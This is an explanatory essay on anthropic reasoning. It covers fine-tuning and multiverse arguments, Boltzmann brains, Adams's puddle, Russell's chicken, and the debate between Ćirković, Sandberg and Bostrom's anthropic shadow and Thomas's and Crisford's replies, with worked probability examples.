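They argue that we don't need to decide between the two. On an estimate that one setting in 10<sup>53</sup> allows life, the narrow range supports design for anyone who gives White's assumption a probability above 2 in 10<sup>53</sup>. Anyone who gives it less must think it less likely than a fair coin landing heads 175 times in a row.

This is a good reply to Weisberg, but it depends heavily on the estimate, which comes from Robin Collins, a philosopher who defends the fine-tuning argument for God. If Fred Adams's much wider ranges meant that one setting in ten allowed life, Bradley's ratio would be only ten. The argument also assumes a designer who is certain to create life, and each added assumption about the designer lowers the prior probability that such a designer exists.

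### What many holes would add

Craig points out in Reasonable Faith that an appeal to the anthropic principle needs a multiverse. The puddle story implicitly includes something like one, since the world is full of holes. If there are a great many universes with different constants, most of them lifeless, then some universe will probably permit life, and observers will find themselves only in universes that do. The constants would then be in the same position as the age of the universe in Dicke's argument, and we should expect to see life-permitting ones. It is less clear whether seeing them is a reason to believe in the other universes.

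The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1987 that fine-tuning is not evidence for many universes, at least when the universes come one after another with randomly chosen constants. He described a gambler who walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that there must have been many rolls earlier that evening. The gambler is wrong, because the chance of a double six on that roll was one in 36 however many rolls came before it. Hacking called this the *inverse gambler's fallacy*.

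Leslie and two other philosophers replied that Hacking's gambler would have seen the roll whatever it was, so there is no selection effect. Nick Bostrom, in the book chapter *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, changes the story so that the gambler waits outside until someone rolls a double six. The chance of being called in is about 3 percent if there is one roll and about 94 percent if there are a hundred. Once inside, this gambler has good reason to think there were many rolls.

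White gave a more careful version of Hacking's objection. We know that *this* universe permits life, not merely that some universe does. More universes make it more likely that some universe will permit life, but they do not change the chance that this one will. White imagines tossing a handful of Scrabble letters and having them spell a line from *Hamlet* on the first try. That would be no reason to think that millions of other people were tossing letters too. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (Landsman 2015) concludes that fine-tuning supports neither design nor a multiverse, because neither properly explains it.

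Bostrom argues that White's view has a strange consequence. White accepts that learning only that *some* universe permits life would support a multiverse. If learning that it is ours cancels this support, then learning that it was some other particular universe would have to give more support than average. But nothing seems to make our universe count for less as evidence, since we live in it only because it permits life. Bostrom adds that in many multiverse theories one process creates all the universes, so one universe can be evidence about the others. This point is less helpful to someone who has no other reason to accept such a theory.

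White and Bostrom disagree about how observers are related to their universe. If we could only have existed in this one, we are like someone watching a single dice roll chosen in advance, and White is right. If observers like us would have existed in any universe that allowed them, we are like the gambler waiting outside. It is hard to see how an experiment could settle which is true.

In *Planetary fine-tuning, cosmological fine-tuning, and the multiverse*, Saad (2025) argues that being unsure is enough to give the multiverse some support. In his example, one coin toss decides whether one or two people will roll a pair of dice. A second toss decides whether you will wake up only if a particular person rolls a double six, or if anyone does. You wake up and see a double six. Having two rollers nearly doubles your chance of waking if anyone's double six will wake you, but makes no difference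 if only a particular person's will. Since you don't know how either coin landed, the probability of two rollers should rise from 50 percent to about 60 percent.

Saad also compares universes with planets. Earth has a mass, orbit and chemistry that suit life, and most planets probably do not. We are not puzzled by this, because astronomers estimate that there are about two trillion galaxies and an average of at least one planet per star. The philosophers Neil Manson and Michael Thrush had pointed out that nobody objects that all these planets fail to explain why *this* planet is habitable. Saad concludes that the same objection to the multiverse is probably mistaken too. He admits that someone in the ancient world could not easily have told whether the existence of many planets would explain why Earth suits life. But we have since found that Earth is special and that there are many planets,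 and he thinks it would be a misleading coincidence if the two facts were unconnected.

The comparison helps, but White can accept most of it. He allows that if we had independent evidence for a multiverse, we would not need to explain why our universe permits life, just as nobody needs to explain why a particular ticket won a lottery. We have that kind of evidence for planets because astronomers have detected them. To refute White, Saad would need to show that people could have inferred that other planets exist from Earth's suitability for life alone. The discovery of those planets is some evidence that the inference would have been sound, but it is only one case.

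### Observers in universes not tuned for life

Craig's most serious objection, which he takes from Collins, is that observers may not need a fine-tuned universe. Given enough time, randomly moving particles could form a single working brain, with false memories of a world around it. Physicists call this a *Boltzmann brain*, after Ludwig Boltzmann. If such brains can exist in universes that are not tuned for life, our being observers does not guarantee that our universe is tuned. In Sober's terms, *P*(*E* | chance, *O*) would be less than 1, and *E* could favour design after all.

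The objection is correct, but it does not entirely remove the selection effect. A brain made of ordinary matter needs stable atoms, even if it lasts only a moment. A universe that recollapsed after one second, or in which no two particles ever met, would have none. A Boltzmann brain could exist without galaxies, long-lived stars or evolution, so the objection applies mainly to the conditions needed for those.

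Some multiverse theories have trouble explaining why our experiences are long and orderly. If a multiverse contained far more Boltzmann brains than evolved creatures, a typical observer would be a lone brain with a brief jumble of experiences, and experiences like ours would be very surprising. A multiverse can explain what we see only if evolved observers are reasonably common among all its observers.

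Craig goes further and asks how anyone could prove that we are not Boltzmann brains. But that doubt would damage his own argument just as much, because a Boltzmann brain has never used a telescope or measured a constant, and would have no reason to trust its memory of reading that the universe is fine-tuned.

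## Does a good fit today promise safety tomorrow?

The puddle shrinks as the sun rises, which is evidence against its belief that all will be well, but in Adams's telling it keeps "frantically hanging on" to that belief. This half of the story has no bearing on the constants of physics, and people who quote the story against fine-tuning often leave it out. Boston University's *Analects of the Core* includes it, along with Adams's comment on it, under the heading "Adams on perspective".

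Adams warned his audience against thinking the same way. He said that everyone knows the Sun will explode one day and people feel they can put off worrying about it, but he called that attitude dangerous. (The Sun is too light to explode. It will swell and then fade, which would also kill anyone still on Earth.) His other example was less than sixteen months away. People feared that many computer programs would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. Adams said nobody could pretend there had been no warning that the century would end. He concluded that we need a larger perspective on who we are and what we are doing "if we are going to survive in the long term".

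Neither example quite matches the puddle's mistake. The programmers who shortened years to two digits expected someone to deal with the problem later, but they did not believe that anyone had designed the calendar for their benefit. Adams also assumed that most of his listeners were atheists, who hardly needed a warning against trusting a creator to look after them. He seems to have had a broader complacency in mind, that of people who are comfortable now and see no need to prepare. This complacency matters more for people than for a puddle, because the puddle would evaporate whatever it believed, while people could rewrite their software.

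### From fit to purpose, and from purpose to safety

The puddle infers from its good fit that somebody wanted it in the hole, and therefore that it will stay there. The first step works only if the fit would be unlikely without a purpose, but an ordinary puddle would have fitted any hole.

Even if the puddle were right that its hole was made for it, it would need to know more before it could feel safe. Its maker might have wanted a puddle only for the morning, might have lost interest since, or might be unable to stop the sun from drying it up. Similarly, the prisoner who survives the firing squad is right to infer that the marksmen planned to miss, but they may have staged a mock execution to frighten him and scheduled the real one for the next day.

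The fine-tuning argument has the same gap. Even if a designer chose the constants so that life would arise, that wouldn't tell us how long any particular form of life will last. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, mention the extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 251 million years ago, which killed up to 96 percent of the Earth's species other than bacteria. It happened under the same constants we have now, and huge volcanic eruptions were a likely cause.

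Someone might have other grounds for expecting protection, such as a promise in scripture, but then the promise, not the constants, would be the reason for the expectation. Someone who explains the constants by chance or by a multiverse learns just as little about the next eruption. Adams's warning therefore applies whatever one concludes about fine-tuning.

### Russell's chicken

The philosopher Bertrand Russell described a different way of becoming too confident. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he wrote of a chicken that expects food whenever it sees the man who has fed it every day of its life. At last the man wrings its neck. Russell thought the chicken needed "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature".

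The chicken extrapolates from a long run of good days, which it can do without any opinion about what the man wants. The puddle woke up only that morning, so it has hardly any past to extrapolate from, and it has been shrinking since sunrise. If it had reasoned like the chicken, it would have noticed this and expected it to continue. The chicken would have benefited from thinking about purposes, because the man was feeding it in order to eat it.

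In the full chapter, available as Standard Ebooks' *On Induction*, Russell asks why we believe that the sun will rise tomorrow. He answers that repetition can make a belief more and more probable but never quite certain, so he was not arguing that we should stop learning from experience. Scientists try to replace rules that have exceptions with laws that have none. "Unsupported bodies fall" fails for balloons, but the law of gravitation covers both the falling stone and the rising balloon. A collision that stopped the Earth turning would end sunrises without breaking any law of motion. The chicken's rule was that the man brings food, and a better one would have explained both the feeding and the killing.

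He also pointed out that an expectation can be reasonable and still turn out false. Someone who has seen many white swans may have good grounds for thinking that all swans are white, even though some are black. By that standard, the chicken may have reasoned well from what little it knew. The puddle is harder to excuse because it had the relevant evidence and ignored it.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

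The chicken's record of its own life was accurate, but a record can also mislead, because the worst disasters leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed this third route to false confidence, which is not Adams's idea and requires no belief in a purpose. Their term *anthropic shadow* refers to the range of past disasters that we could not discover because we would not be here if they had happened. For instance, we could never find that an asteroid 100 kilometres across had hit the Earth in the last million years.

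Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption, in a fixed stretch of the past. It happens with probability *P*, and if it happens, observers survive it with probability *Q*. Survivors then find the catastrophe in their past with probability

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, then out of a thousand planets, the catastrophe misses 500 and strikes the other 500, where observers survive on 50. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, 50 have a catastrophe in their past, or one in 11 (about 0.09). The true probability was 0.5, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that survivors who relied on their history would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

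The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they wrote, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They applied this to an argument about particle accelerators. Some physicists had worried that a collision might trigger *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy the Earth and everything around it. Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied in 1983 that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without triggering it. Ćirković and colleagues thought this should not reassure us, because if one had, nobody would be around to report it.

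They attributed this flaw only to estimates of natural risk that rest mainly on the Earth's own past. Astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes, and they know enough about nearby stars to judge how likely one is to pass close to us, so estimates of these risks depend much less on our having survived.

They plotted known craters by size and age and found almost no large, recent ones, a possible sign of the shadow. The clear exception was the crater from the impact 65 million years ago that probably ended the age of the dinosaurs. A reader who redrew the plot in the online discussion *Anthropic shadow or the dark dusk of disaster* found even less sign of the effect. The plot was weak evidence anyway, since large craters would also be scarce if large impacts were rare.

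### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic about the thousand planets but denies that survivors should correct their estimates. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he imagines a man called Jack who lives after a long series of periods, each with the same unknown probability *P* of an eruption. Jack knows *Q* and estimates *P* by counting the eruptions in the geological record. Thomas argues that Jack should expect *P* to be close to the frequency he finds, just as if he were estimating a coin's bias from a series of tosses.

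If there were *n* periods, the probability of *k* eruptions with observers surviving them all is

*C* × *P*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> × *Q*<sup>*k*</sup>,

where *C* is the number of ways to place *k* eruptions among *n* periods. Jack has to compare this probability for different values of *P*. Since *Q*<sup>*k*</sup> is the same for all of them, it drops out of the comparison, and what remains is the formula for a coin that lands heads *k* times in *n* tosses. Ćirković and colleagues gave the same formula, in other letters, when they extended their model to a series of disasters.

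Suppose Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods, and *Q* is again 0.1. He is choosing between *P* = 1/2, which is 5.5 times the frequency he observed, and *P* = 1/11, which matches it.

| | If *P* = 1/2 | If *P* = 1/11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | *P* = 1/11, by about 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that they survive | 39% | 9.9% | *P* = 1/2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
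| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | *P* = 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

The shadow argument relies on the middle row. Even if the rate of eruptions is high, we would expect survivors to have seen few of them. But a high rate leaves very few survivors, so Jack's survival is strong evidence that the rate is low. Thomas compares leaving this out to judging a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

The same reasoning applies in the extreme case where every eruption is fatal. Jack is then bound to find no eruptions in his past. According to Thomas, he should still conclude that eruptions are rare, just as he would conclude that a coin was very unlikely to land heads after seeing it land tails a thousand times in a row.

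Someone might object that Jack, unlike a person tossing a coin, could not have seen any other result. In reply, Thomas introduces Jill, who has studied the Earth's history from her home on Mars, where there are no eruptions. If an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, Jill would still exist and could have discovered it. She should clearly take the Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about the Earth that she knows. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how either of them could learn anything about volcanoes from that.

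Toby Crisford had made a similar case two years earlier in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using a game of Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in a thousand and the other once in a thousand. You pull the trigger, survive, and have to play again with either gun. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about one time in a thousand. You therefore have reason to keep your gun, which you wouldn't have if your survival were no evidence about which gun you had picked.

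Ignoring our survival can also make an estimate less accurate. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid the shadow by using the date at which the Earth formed. If vacuum decay or a similar event were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred, with 95 percent confidence, that such events happen on average no more than once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets a stronger limit, once in 4.5 billion years, using only the fact that none has happened here in 13.7 billion years.

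### What remains in dispute

Crisford found one set of assumptions that brings the shadow back. Suppose there are so many inhabited planets that some will almost certainly last a million years, however dangerous planets are. If we then reason as though we had been picked at random from only the observers looking back on a million years of survival, our own survival is no evidence of how dangerous planets are. Crisford objects that there is no good reason to choose so narrow a group, and that it is unclear what would count as the same stage of history on an alien planet.

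Most of the effect disappears when the group of observers is wider. Lukas Finnveden worked through a case with two planets in the comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about Thomas's paper. The chance of extinction after the first period is either 1/2 or 1/10, and both are equally plausible at the start. Someone alive in the second period who uses ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50 percent to about 36 percent. If they instead reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers on both planets, they lower it to about 38 percent. A full anthropic shadow would have left it at 50 percent.

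Thomas avoids choosing a group by holding that, in ordinary situations, we should match our expectations to known chances without first imagining that we do not know who we are. Thomas expects this to be controversial, and philosophers who work on such puzzles disagree about it. But the correction that Ćirković and colleagues proposed would hold only on an unusual view, and they did not argue for one.

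The answer affects more than accelerators. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the shadow and estimates that it usually shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. Turchin worries more that some catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off. If Thomas is right, our survival doesn't support that worry, though climate studies might.

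The shadow does distort what we can learn about other planets. Ćirković (2007) used the same model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* to ask whether the Earth's history of disasters is typical of the galaxy. If some planets are much more dangerous than others, observers will mostly find themselves on the safer ones, and they would be wrong to assume that the rest are equally safe. They have to look at other planetary systems to find out. The nearby star Tau Ceti, for example, seems to have about ten times as much cometary and asteroidal material around it as the Sun has, so the Earth's calm past can be poor evidence about a planet there even if it is good evidence about the Earth.

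Thomas's defence of the historical record also assumes that the danger stays the same from one period to the next. The puddle's danger changed, so it could have survived any number of cool nights and still had no evidence of what a warm morning would do. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that human extinction would take events that have been either very improbable in the past or entirely unprecedented. The computer failures people feared in 2000 would have been unprecedented, since there were no computers at the end of any earlier century.
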